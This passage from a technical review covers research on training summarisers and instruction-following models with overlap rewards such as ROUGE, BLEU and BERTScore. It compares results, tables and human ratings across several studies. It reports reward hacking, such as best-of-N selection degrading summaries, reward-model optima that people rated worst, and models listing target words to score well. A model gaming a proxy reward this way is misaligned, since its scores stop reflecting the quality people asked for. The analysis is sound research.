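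The supervised term restrains the policy, as a KL penalty does, but pulls it towards the reference summaries rather than the starting model's output. If the references are poor, the supervised term will not correct the reward, because both depend on the same references.

### Picking the best of 2,048 summaries

If broken sentences were the only problem, ROUGE should work well for choosing among fluent summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues ran a test of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They fine-tuned pretrained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as references. They also paid people to compare pairs of summaries, and trained reward models to predict which one a person would prefer.

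In the best-of-*N* test, Stiennon and colleagues had a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters write *N* summaries of a post, then kept the one with the highest score. They tried values of *N* up to 2,048, scoring with ROUGE and with three learned reward models, and had people judge the selected summaries. The test involves no training, so *N* sets how strongly the procedure optimises the score.

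Picking the summary with the highest ROUGE score from *N* candidates did not consistently improve quality. Human preference for the chosen summaries peaked at a smaller *N* than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level, then fell much faster.

This is a gentler test than reinforcement learning, because every candidate is something that the supervised model wrote unaided. The KL divergence between the best-of-N output and the ordinary output is

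$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to only 6.6 for *N* = 2,048. The paper's final 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with PPO on a learned reward, reached 18.0. The comparison is rough, since PPO moved further than best-of-N for the same reward and similar quality. ROUGE also had an advantage that no deployed summariser has, because it could compare each candidate with the reference for that very post.

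The references themselves limit what such a procedure can achieve. A perfect ROUGE score requires the reference's own words, and a judge who compares a text with its exact copy has no reason to prefer either, so preference would settle at 50%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback did better than that: people preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. (The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about five points of their preference rate.)

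One of the paper's examples is a post by someone who had had a girlfriend for three years but had never been on a date. The poster's own summary describes the upcoming outing as a first date after three years in a relationship. The feedback model's summary correctly describes it as a "first ever date". The supervised model's summary omits that it is a first date, yet its ROUGE-1 score against the poster's summary is 0.48, slightly higher than the feedback model's 0.45. The feedback models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised ones across the Reddit test posts.

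ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When people compared two samples from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, ROUGE agreed with their choice 57.7% of the time. For two samples from a larger model trained on human feedback, it agreed 49.9% of the time, which is about chance. People also found these comparisons harder, and their agreement with one another fell from 68.6% to 60.4%, but the larger reward model still agreed with them 62.3% of the time. GRPO also compares samples from a single model during training.

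The learned rewards also had limits. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Quality rose and then fell, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least. The reward models also gave too much credit for length, but they were sensitive to changes of meaning. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the two final reward models scored the original higher about 93% and 97% of the time. Such a swap would barely change the ROUGE-1 score.

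### Small gains from a stronger summariser

Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021), in *RewardsOfSum*, returned to ROUGE-L as a training reward with PEGASUS, a large network pretrained for summarisation. They fine-tuned it on each of nine datasets with the supervised loss, and then continued with a mixed loss. They tested two changes to self-critical training. The first ignores any sample that scores below the greedy summary, so the advantage becomes

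$$\max\left(0,\ r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\right)$$

In the earlier example, the sample that scored 0.33 against a greedy score of 0.40 would count as 0 instead of −0.07. Parnell and colleagues reasoned that a middling ROUGE score is weak evidence that a summary is bad. In the second change, the model produces two or three candidate summaries for each document, and training shifts probability towards those with higher scores.

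With the full training data, the first method raised ROUGE-1 by 1.8 points on a collection of emails, by 1.4 on XSum (one-sentence news summaries) and by 1.3 on American legislative bills. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.3 and ROUGE-2 fell by 0.4. With only 1,000 training examples, both methods lowered all three ROUGE scores on the emails. Parnell and colleagues conclude that a ROUGE reward "does not easily translate into improved performance". The improvement is modest given that ROUGE was both the reward and the test, and they did not ask people whether the summaries were better.

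They found that, on the datasets with medium-length summaries, the retrained models generally used more phrases that were absent from the source, which goes against the worry that a ROUGE reward encourages copying. For three-word phrases on CNN/Daily Mail, the share rose by up to 13.8 percentage points. The reference writers may have used such phrases too, but a new phrase can also be false, and the count does not separate false phrases from accurate ones.

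The scores depended heavily on how the supervised loss and the reward were weighted. In trial runs with standard REINFORCE on the full CNN/Daily Mail data, ROUGE-1 was 35.6 when the supervised loss had 90% of the weight, 24.4 at 50% and 3.5 at 10%. Unstable training is a more likely cause than reward hacking, which can't explain a collapse in the reward itself. Parnell and colleagues updated the model after every document, whereas Paulus and colleagues used batches of 50 and a learning rate one-fifth as high, and could train on the reward alone without a collapse. In the shorter trials with 1,000 examples, a supervised weight of 10% still gave a ROUGE-1 of 40.3.

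The model also generated its samples in an unusual way, choosing each word after seeing the reference's preceding words instead of its own. The reward therefore did not score the summaries the model would write unaided, and training did nothing to remove exposure bias.

A change in summary length can also raise ROUGE. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO. The reward came from a network trained to tell reference summaries from corrupted text, plus a penalty for excess length. On XSum, this model scored 0.39 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.26 for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model's summaries were on average 42 words too long, and when Solway cut them off at the first line break, their score rose to 0.40.

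### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The best case for an overlap reward is still the work of Chang and colleagues, who trained models to follow instructions, not to summarise, with BLEU as the only reward. BLEU combines precision for runs of one to four words with a penalty for brevity:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

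Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for runs of *n* words, $w_n$ is its weight, *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the closest reference. Padding an output lowers its precision, and the penalty applies if the output is shorter than the reference, so changing the length is not an easy way to raise the score.

Before training any models, the researchers compared BLEU with human preferences on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU matched the human choice 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%, and a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 65.1%. With a single reference from a strong model, ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

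This is far above the 57.7% that Stiennon and colleagues found for ROUGE, but the comparisons were easier. The two answers in a pair usually came from different chatbots, and Chang and colleagues left out pairs that people had called a tie. One answer might be in the wrong language or miss the question, and overlap with a good reference is likely to reveal that. Stiennon and colleagues compared samples from the same model so that differences in general quality between models would not affect the result.

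In training, GRPO sampled eight answers to each of the 5,000 low-BLEU prompts. People had written just under half of the references in the larger pool from which these prompts came, and language models had written the rest. One pass took 1,250 steps. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks, whose averages were:

| Starting model | Before | Supervised, one pass | Supervised, 1,250 steps | BLEU reward | Learned reward |
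|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The BLEU reward improved all three models. It scored higher than the learned reward on Llama and came within 2.4 points of it on the two Qwen models. Whether it beat supervised training on the same references depends on how the amount of training is matched. When each method made one pass over the data, BLEU scored higher on both Qwen models. When each took 1,250 steps, supervised training scored higher on both Qwen models and the two methods tied on Llama. Neither comparison is entirely fair, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, because the methods learn in different ways.

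Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models trained with BLEU and with the learned reward. They had not set up the task and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, and the two annotators agreed only moderately, so the results support the claim that BLEU works about as well as the learned reward, but not that it works better.

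Training on BLEU did not make the answers less factual. An automatic checker split the answers into claims and searched the web for support. On questions about current facts, it found support for 63.9% of the BLEU-trained model's claims, compared with 56.0% for the model trained on the learned reward and 57.2% for the supervised model. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest precision on two sets of questions that require long answers.

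As a side effect, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", which opens fewer than 1% of the references. The word adds almost nothing to the BLEU score, so Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining.

### A model that can only choose paragraphs

*LexLattice* removes the risk of broken sentences by copying paragraphs from the source instead of generating text. It summarises European Union laws in 24 languages by scoring the paragraphs of each law, selecting the highest-scoring ones until they fill the length of the reference summary, and printing them in their original order. Because the reference fixes the length, the model also cannot raise its reward by adding words.

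Reinforcement learning barely changed ROUGE-1, which rose from 54.81 to 54.96 in English and fell from 58.75 to 58.62 in French. ROUGE-L rose more, by 0.5 points in English and 1.6 in French. The supervised stage had already achieved most of the available gain, because it trained the model to imitate an algorithm that picks, one at a time, the paragraphs that most improve ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, also rose in 21 of the 24 languages. It fell by less than 0.4 points in Bulgarian, Danish and Dutch, even though ROUGE-1 rose in Danish and Dutch. Each system was trained only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

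In a second check, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke each reference into legal facts and measured what share of them the chosen paragraphs covered and how much of the chosen text was relevant. After reinforcement learning, coverage rose from 44.4% to 45.3% and relevance from 75.3% to 77.2%. The paper's table marks only the gain in relevance as statistically significant compared with the supervised version. People did not rate the summaries, and the model was not asked to judge whether they were faithful, since every paragraph came word for word from the law.

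### Which conditions make the difference?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can isolate the cause of success or failure.

| Experiment | Model before the overlap score is applied | References | Restraint | Judges of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | small network trained on news summaries | news-site highlights | none, or the supervised loss | crowd workers |
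| Stiennon and colleagues | pretrained, then fine-tuned on Reddit | posters' own summaries | chooses among the model's own samples | trained labellers |
| Parnell and colleagues | pretrained, then fine-tuned on each dataset | nine datasets | the supervised loss | none beyond ROUGE |
| Chang and colleagues | pretrained; only Llama fine-tuned first | people and language models | one pass over 5,000 prompts | a language model and two co-authors |
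| *LexLattice* | paragraph scorer trained on high-ROUGE choices | official summaries of laws | cannot write | a language model |

Training on ROUGE would probably produce fewer broken sentences today than it did in 2017. Paulus and colleagues used a small recurrent network that had learned to write mainly from 287,000 news articles and their summaries. It could produce a stray "And." often enough for the reward to reinforce it. A large pretrained model seldom writes such fragments, so the reward would have fewer to reinforce. But more fluent summaries do not make ROUGE a better measure of meaning. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from a pretrained model, and heavy selection by ROUGE still made its summaries worse.

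An overlap reward also helps only if the model's outputs have obvious faults to correct. Chang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts of different difficulty. The benchmark average was 34.3 before training. It rose to 45.3 with the prompts on which the model had the lowest BLEU and to 40.7 with random prompts, but fell to 33.4 with prompts on which its BLEU was already high. This would fit the small gains that Parnell and colleagues and *LexLattice* found with summarisers that had already had supervised training.

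The quality of the summaries depends on the references as well as the model. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate CNN/Daily Mail references on a seven-point scale. The references averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23, or 5.68 after an adjustment for length. In 20 cases where people had strongly preferred the article's opening, 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references were highlights from news websites, written for readers who had already seen the headline. Training on ROUGE with such references rewards a model for leaving out key points and adding information that is not in the article.

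A capable model does not always write useful references. When the model was trained on the 1,000 hardest prompts, references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its benchmark average to 42.4, while those from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it only to 34.6, almost no gain. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, but the model being trained could write at most 512. BLEU's brevity penalty would reduce the score of even a 512-token answer by about a quarter against a 670-token reference.

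How well word overlap tracks quality also depends on the task. In instruction following, an answer's exact words often show whether it is right, as in the earlier example of the world's population. Competent summaries of the same article share its names and subject, so more of the difference in their ROUGE scores comes from wording and choice of details. Only 390 of the roughly 18,000 chatbot prompts that Chang and colleagues sorted by type asked for a summary, so their agreement figures provide little evidence about summarisation.

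The effect of limiting optimisation is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied the KL penalty while training a summariser on ROUGE. The closest evidence is the best-of-*N* test, which varied *N* instead. Stopping at a smaller *N* avoided the decline seen at larger values, but even at the best *N* for ROUGE, people liked the summaries selected with it less than the best ones selected with a learned reward.

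## Does BERTScore fall when ROUGE is optimised?

BERTScore fell on two datasets when Li, Lei and colleagues trained a summariser on ROUGE-L alone in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019). They trained the same network in six ways and reported both scores for each, so this is the most direct test of whether the two diverge. In later runs with pretrained models, both scores rose.

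The 2019 network was small and recurrent, with 256 numbers in its hidden state, and could copy words from the article. All six versions began with supervised training, and five then had self-critical training with different rewards. The datasets were Gigaword, which pairs 3.8 million short news texts with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries run to several sentences. BERTScore was computed without the optional weighting for rare words.

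| Training after the supervised stage | Gigaword ROUGE-L | Gigaword BERTScore F1 | CNN/Daily Mail ROUGE-L | CNN/Daily Mail BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.77 | 65.78 | 29.46 | 62.77 |
| ROUGE-L | 42.73 | 61.46 | 33.89 | 60.11 |
| ROUGE-L and supervised loss | 42.72 | 66.50 | 33.07 | 61.38 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 42.95 | 66.48 | 33.61 | 65.01 |
| BERTScore and supervised loss | 42.29 | 67.02 | 31.28 | 66.64 |
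| BERTScore | 41.73 | 67.06 | 30.96 | 66.93 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 2.0 points on Gigaword and lowered BERTScore by 4.3. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-L rose by 4.4 points and BERTScore fell by 2.7. When the supervised loss was added, BERTScore on Gigaword rose by 0.7 points instead of falling, with almost no loss of ROUGE-L. On CNN/Daily Mail, BERTScore still fell, but by only 1.4 points, about half as much as before. One possible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues tuned the weight of the supervised loss on Gigaword but reused Paulus and colleagues' weight of 0.0016 for CNN/Daily Mail. Longer summaries also give a weak model more chances to make mistakes.

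The version trained on both scores shows that the fall was avoidable. Its loss was

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{BERTScore}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{ROUGE-L}}$$

where each part is the self-critical loss with that score as the reward. Because both parts multiply the same log-probabilities, this is equivalent to rewarding the average of the two scores. On CNN/Daily Mail this version came within 0.3 points of the highest ROUGE-L, and its BERTScore was 4.9 points higher than with ROUGE-L alone. On Gigaword it had the highest ROUGE-L of all. The network could therefore write summaries that did well on both scores, but a ROUGE-L reward does not favour them over other summaries with the same overlap.

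Rewarding BERTScore alone also raised ROUGE-L slightly on both datasets, whereas *Beyond Overlap Metrics* found that rewarding only semantic similarity tended to reduce overlap.

### Different words or broken text?

The fall in BERTScore is odd, because a word that matches the reference exactly normally raises both scores. If the reference has "cut", replacing "axed" with "cut" raises ROUGE a lot and BERTScore a little. A preference for the reference's wording cannot by itself explain a drop of four points, so something else in the summaries must have got worse.

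On Gigaword, BERTScore precision fell from 67.6 to 60.9 under the ROUGE-L reward, but recall fell only from 64.5 to 62.7. This suggests that the summaries still had fairly close counterparts for most of the reference (recall) but contained more words that resembled nothing in it (precision).

A rough calculation shows how much worse those words were. Suppose that ROUGE-L approximates the share of a summary's words that match the reference, and that each matching word has a similarity of 0.90. For the supervised model, matching words then contribute 0.41 × 0.90, or 0.37, to a precision of 0.68. The other 59% of the words must supply the remaining 0.31, an average similarity of about 0.52. The same calculation for the model trained on ROUGE-L gives about 0.39. (Matching words may also have lost some similarity, since their embeddings depend on the words around them.)

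Li and colleagues had expected BERTScore to fall, reasoning that optimising ROUGE makes sentences less readable. Paulus and colleagues' readability ratings support this, as they fell sharply when ROUGE-L was the only reward. The pattern is less distinctive on CNN/Daily Mail, where precision and recall fell by similar amounts, 2.9 and 2.5 points.

Repetition is one likely fault. Paulus and colleagues stopped their models from repeating themselves at test time, but Li and colleagues did not, because they wanted to see what training alone would produce. They measured repeated single words on Gigaword and repeated five-word phrases on CNN/Daily Mail, along with the share of phrases absent from the article.

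| Training after the supervised stage | Gigaword: repeated words | CNN/Daily Mail: repeated phrases | CNN/Daily Mail: phrases not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and supervised loss | 11.6% | 66.8% | 21.3% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 18.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| BERTScore and supervised loss | 20.2% | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| BERTScore | 7.2% | 22.0% | 41.4% |

Two-thirds of the five-word phrases produced by the model in the first row were repeats, even though its training included the supervised loss for stability. The table omits the model trained on ROUGE-L alone and the supervised model, so it cannot show how much of the repetition came from the ROUGE reward.

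One of the paper's sample outputs suggests that the reward may not have discouraged repetition. The reference is "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro". The model trained on ROUGE-L and the supervised loss wrote the same sentence with "eu" for "european". The model trained on BERTScore wrote that too, but ended with "euro euro". The paper reports a ROUGE score of 93.47 for both, although the extra "euro" has no remaining word to match and should lower precision. The scoring software may have ignored repeated words. If the same software computed the reward, the network could repeat a word without losing reward.

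BERTScore also fell only slightly for the version with the repeated word, from 96.63 to 95.05. It fell much further, to 90.38, for a version that ended with "adopting euro", although the article does say the vote was about adopting the euro. Similarly, on CNN/Daily Mail, half of the five-word phrases from the model trained with the combined reward were repeats, yet its BERTScore was 2.2 points above the supervised model's. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain why BERTScore fell under the ROUGE-L reward. Fragments and stray words, like those in the summary of the Jenson Button article, may account for some of the rest of the fall. Li and colleagues print no summaries from the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so readers cannot check this.

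Another sample shows the advantage of a BERTScore reward. In the reference summary, the Bombay share index "falls". The model trained on ROUGE-L and the supervised loss wrote "sensitive index down on bombay stock exchange", and both models trained on BERTScore without ROUGE wrote "drops" instead of "down". ROUGE stayed at 45.62 because neither word matches "falls", while BERTScore rose from 70.03 to 73.92.

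### Which summaries did people prefer?

Li and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of summaries for 500 randomly chosen items. The workers saw the source text but not the reference, and decided which summary was more relevant and which was more fluent. One summary in each pair came from the model trained on ROUGE-L and the supervised loss, and the other came from a different model. The table shows how often the workers preferred each model's summary. The remaining comparisons were ties.

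| Other model's reward | Dataset | More relevant: other / ROUGE-L | More fluent: other / ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Gigaword | 45.4% / 27.2% | 45.4% / 28.8% |
| BERTScore | CNN/Daily Mail | 48.7% / 38.5% | 54.0% / 31.7% |
| BERTScore and supervised loss | Gigaword | 31.0% / 25.2% | 40.2% / 19.6% |
| BERTScore and supervised loss | CNN/Daily Mail | 51.1% / 34.1% | 55.8% / 28.5% |

The workers preferred the models trained on BERTScore in every comparison. On CNN/Daily Mail, however, the competing model's summaries were full of repetition, which may explain much of the preference on fluency. The results might have been closer if Li and colleagues had blocked repetition.

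The size of the BERTScore gap was also a poor guide to how strongly people preferred one model. The model trained on BERTScore alone led the ROUGE-L model by 0.6 points of BERTScore on Gigaword and 5.6 on CNN/Daily Mail, but its lead in human-judged relevance was larger on Gigaword, at 18 percentage points compared with 10. Nobody rated summaries from the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so the human comparison does not cover the largest falls in BERTScore.

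### Do pretrained models show the same fall?

The 2019 result is now mainly of historical interest, because it came from a small recurrent network, which is a poor proxy for current models. Two later papers fine-tuned pretrained networks with ROUGE but not BERTScore in the reward, and reported both scores. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained T5-base (220 million parameters) using PPO with a KL penalty. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* trained Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters) using GRPO, and rewarded both a high geometric mean of three ROUGE scores and a suitable length. Its datasets were Multi-News, where each summary covers several news articles, and Multi-XScience, where the model writes a related-work paragraph from the abstracts of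 scientific papers.

| Model and dataset | Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, CNN/Daily Mail | none | 37.2 | 24.7 | 86.4 |
| | ROUGE-1 reward | 41.0 | 28.3 | 87.6 |
| | supervised | 41.1 | 27.6 | 87.6 |
| | supervised, then ROUGE-1 reward | 41.7 | 29.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen, Multi-News | none | 27.2 | 15.0 | 84.2 |
| | ROUGE and length reward | 41.4 | 19.2 | 84.9 |
| | supervised | 43.2 | 20.5 | 85.2 |
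| Qwen, Multi-XScience | none | 25.1 | 13.5 | 82.2 |
| | ROUGE and length reward | 35.2 | 18.1 | 84.9 |
| | supervised | 33.6 | 18.3 | 85.0 |

("None" means no further training of the published model.) BERTScore's values depend on the network that supplies the embeddings, so only the direction of change can be compared with the 2019 results. Zhang and colleagues found no configuration that was clearly best, and different papers use different ones.

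BERTScore rose above its starting value in all four runs with a ROUGE reward. The T5 run that began with supervised training most closely matches the 2019 experiment by Li and colleagues. BERTScore rose by 0.6 points in that run, whereas they had found a fall of 2.7. A second embedding score, which compares whole summaries using a version of Llama 3, also rose on Multi-News and Multi-XScience after training on ROUGE. In the earlier *LexLattice* results, BERTScore rose in 21 of 24 languages, but that model can only copy paragraphs.

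For Qwen, much of the improvement may have come from better control of length. In early trials without a suitable length reward, the model's summaries were up to five times the target length. Shortening them would raise ROUGE and could raise BERTScore too, whatever else the model learned. In the T5 run, summaries had to be 50 to 100 tokens long, and an adaptive KL penalty kept the policy near its starting model. Training after the supervised stage lasted 256,000 steps. If each generated token counts as a step, as in the paper's description of the method, the model wrote only about 5,000 summaries.

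The gain in BERTScore did not come with better human ratings. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 summaries per model for coherence and quality. The supervised model averaged 4.25 for coherence and 3.99 for quality, and the model further trained with PPO averaged 4.21 and 3.97. Chance could easily explain these differences. The paper does not state which reward was used to train the rated PPO model. The raters did not have to read the whole article, and they rated the reference summaries lower (3.89 and 3.77) than either model's summaries.

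An automatic check of faithfulness used an entailment score to estimate whether the article supports the summary. With the ROUGE-1 reward, this score rose from 0.654 to 0.722 when the model had supervised training first, but fell from 0.654 to 0.622 when it did not.

T5 did produce something like the 2019 pattern on a different task, in which the model must write a sensible sentence containing a given list of words. Trained on ROUGE-1 without a supervised stage, it scored 53.7 on ROUGE-1, compared with 50.3 for the supervised model, but its BERTScore was 89.6, compared with 92.9. Because ROUGE-1 doesn't depend on word order, a model can get most of the reward by listing the given words. On ROUGE-2, which depends on order, it scored 9.3, compared with 17.5 for the supervised model.

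When the same reward followed supervised training, ROUGE-1 was again 53.7 but BERTScore was 93.0. Two models can thus have the same ROUGE-1 but write sentences of very different quality, depending on the model that training started from. Ramamurthy and colleagues explain that a KL penalty can hurt when the starting model is bad at the task, because it keeps the policy close to a model that writes nonsense. However, a good starting model does not guarantee success without a KL penalty. Li and colleagues also started from a supervised network, but their loss for the ROUGE-L reward had no KL penalty.

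These runs suggest that a fall in BERTScore can be avoided with a pretrained model and moderate training. That may not hold for a much larger model, or for one trained on ROUGE for far longer with a weak KL penalty.

### Both scores rise on Spanish clinical reports

The most recent of these experiments used a larger model, but rewarded BERTScore as well as ROUGE. Grazhdanski (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Spanish Clinical Case Report Summarization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 500 case reports, sampling six summaries for each. The reward was

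$$r = 1.5 \times \text{ROUGE-L} + 3 \times \text{BERTScore} + 0.5 \times f$$

where *f* scores whether the output has the required format. The model therefore had a direct incentive to raise BERTScore, and the result cannot show what ROUGE alone would have done. Grazhdanski also trained a version of Llama 3 that had already been adapted to biomedical text. On 92 reports held back for validation, the scores were:

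| Model | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no training | 22.07 | 42.57 | 28.04 | 75.29 |
| Llama 3.1, supervised | 11.64 | 49.44 | 18.84 | 71.33 |
| Llama 3.1, GRPO | 26.36 | 36.77 | 29.46 | 75.83 |
| Biomedical Llama 3, no training | 22.40 | 31.46 | 26.18 | 75.75 |
| Biomedical Llama 3, GRPO | 26.79 | 34.74 | 28.38 | 75.08 |

GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 10.6 points of ROUGE-L and 4.5 of BERTScore. But the supervised model was a weak baseline, since it scored well below the same model with no training. Grazhdanski suggests that 500 examples or a single pass over them may have been too little training. The supervised model's high recall and very low precision also suggest that its summaries were too long. GRPO gained only 1.4 points of ROUGE-L and 0.5 of BERTScore over the untrained model. Precision rose and recall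 fell on both scores, as one would expect if the main change was shorter summaries.

With the biomedical model, ROUGE-L rose by 2.2 points and BERTScore fell by 0.7, even though BERTScore had twice ROUGE-L's weight in the reward. A fall that small on 92 reports may be due to chance. BERTScore also has less influence on the reward than its weight suggests, because it varies less than ROUGE-L. The GRPO and supervised models differ by 10.6 points in ROUGE-L and 4.5 in BERTScore. Multiplied by their weights of 1.5 and 3, these gaps become 15.9 and 13.5, so ROUGE-L would contribute slightly more to the difference in reward.

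### How to read the two scores together

If both scores rise, training has probably removed faults that lowered both, such as excess length or irrelevant text. This is an improvement, but it is weak evidence that the model conveys meaning better, because BERTScore also rises when a summary contains more of the reference's exact words. The rise also does not establish that the summaries are true, since a single wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its BERTScore. A comparison with a well-trained supervised model of similar output length would show whether the reward had contributed anything beyond removing these faults.

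If ROUGE rises and BERTScore stays level, the extra word matches have brought no measurable gain in similarity. On Multi-XScience, for example, the model trained on ROUGE beat the supervised model by 1.6 points of ROUGE-1, but their BERTScores differed by only 0.1. The ROUGE-trained model also scored slightly lower on ROUGE-L, so it had matched more of the reference's words without putting more of them in the same order. This would fit a model that has learned little beyond the reference writers' favourite words. It could also mean that the summaries have improved or worsened in ways BERTScore does not measure, and human ratings would be needed to tell.

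A clear fall in BERTScore is a stronger warning, because the extra exact matches should have raised it. The fall suggests that the rest of the summary has moved away from the reference, through fragments, irrelevant additions or invented content. Someone still has to read the summaries to find the cause, but repetition rates and separate figures for precision and recall help to narrow it down.

BERTScore also fell when ROUGE was not part of the reward, so the fall alone does not show that rewarding ROUGE caused it. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* also trained Qwen on a reward model built from human preferences, again with a length reward but without ROUGE. On Multi-News, ROUGE-1 rose from 27.2 to 33.1 while BERTScore fell from 84.2 to 81.9. Li and colleagues found the same divergence when they trained on ROUGE-L.

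## How well do ROUGE and BERTScore track human judgement?

A fall in BERTScore matters most if BERTScore reflects what readers value better than ROUGE does. Researchers test this by asking people to rate summaries and checking how well each score matches the ratings. In most of these tests, both scores match the ratings only loosely. Which score does better varies between tests and depends a lot on what the raters had to judge.

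### Ranking models and ranking summaries

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, set out two ways to measure agreement. Suppose that *J* models each summarise the same *n* documents. Let $s_{ij}$ be model *j*'s summary of document *i*, *m* the automatic score, *h* the human rating and *K* a correlation coefficient. System-level correlation averages over the documents first and then compares the models:

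$$K_{\text{sys}} = K\left(\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m(s_{i1}), \dots, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i m(s_{iJ})\right],\ \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(s_{i1}), \dots, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(s_{iJ})\right]\right)$$

Summary-level correlation compares the summaries of each document first and then averages the results:

$$K_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i K\left(\left[m(s_{i1}), \dots, m(s_{iJ})\right],\ \left[h(s_{i1}), \dots, h(s_{iJ})\right]\right)$$

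A made-up case with two models and three documents shows how far apart the two can be:

| Document | Model X: readers | Model X: score | Model Y: readers | Model Y: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Average | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.35 |

X has a higher average score than Y, and readers also rate X higher on average, so the system-level correlation is 1. But on two of the three documents the worse summary gets the higher score, so the summary-level correlation is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or −0.33.

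This score would identify the better model but make a poor reward. GRPO and self-critical training both compare a summary's reward only with the rewards of other summaries of the same document. If the two summaries of document 1 were samples from a single policy, training would reinforce the worse one. Samples from one policy also tend to be more alike than summaries from different models, so even a high summary-level correlation may overstate how well a score works as a reward.

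### How often does ROUGE pick a good summary?

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested ROUGE against existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. For each article, four summaries came from models, two of which were built by Paulus and colleagues, and the fifth was the reference summary. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and among the top two for its article.

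| Score | Rank correlation with ratings | Share of its picks that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 39% | 43% |
| BERT similarity | 0.312 | 44% | 48% |
| Learned reward | 0.505 | 56% | 61% |

About six in ten of the summaries that ROUGE-L picked out were not good by this standard. The BERT row is for a metric that compares one vector for the whole summary with one for the reference. This metric is different from BERTScore, and it did only slightly better than ROUGE.

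Böhm and colleagues trained the reward in the last row on the ratings themselves. A frozen BERT network turns the article and the summary into vectors, and a small network on top converts these into a number *r*. No reference is needed. For two summaries of the same article, the model's probability of preferring the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

and training raises the probability of whichever summary people rated higher. The figures in the table come from ratings held back from training.

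Böhm and colleagues then trained one summariser twice, once with its original ROUGE reward and once with the learned one. Reinforcement learning taught it which sentences to select, and a fixed network rephrased them. Switching to the learned reward lowered ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a scale of 1 to 3. The learned-reward version got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered 20 articles. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because they stopped the learned-reward summaries at roughly the length of the ROUGE-trained ones. Repetition may explain some of it, because six of the ROUGE-trained summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward summaries.

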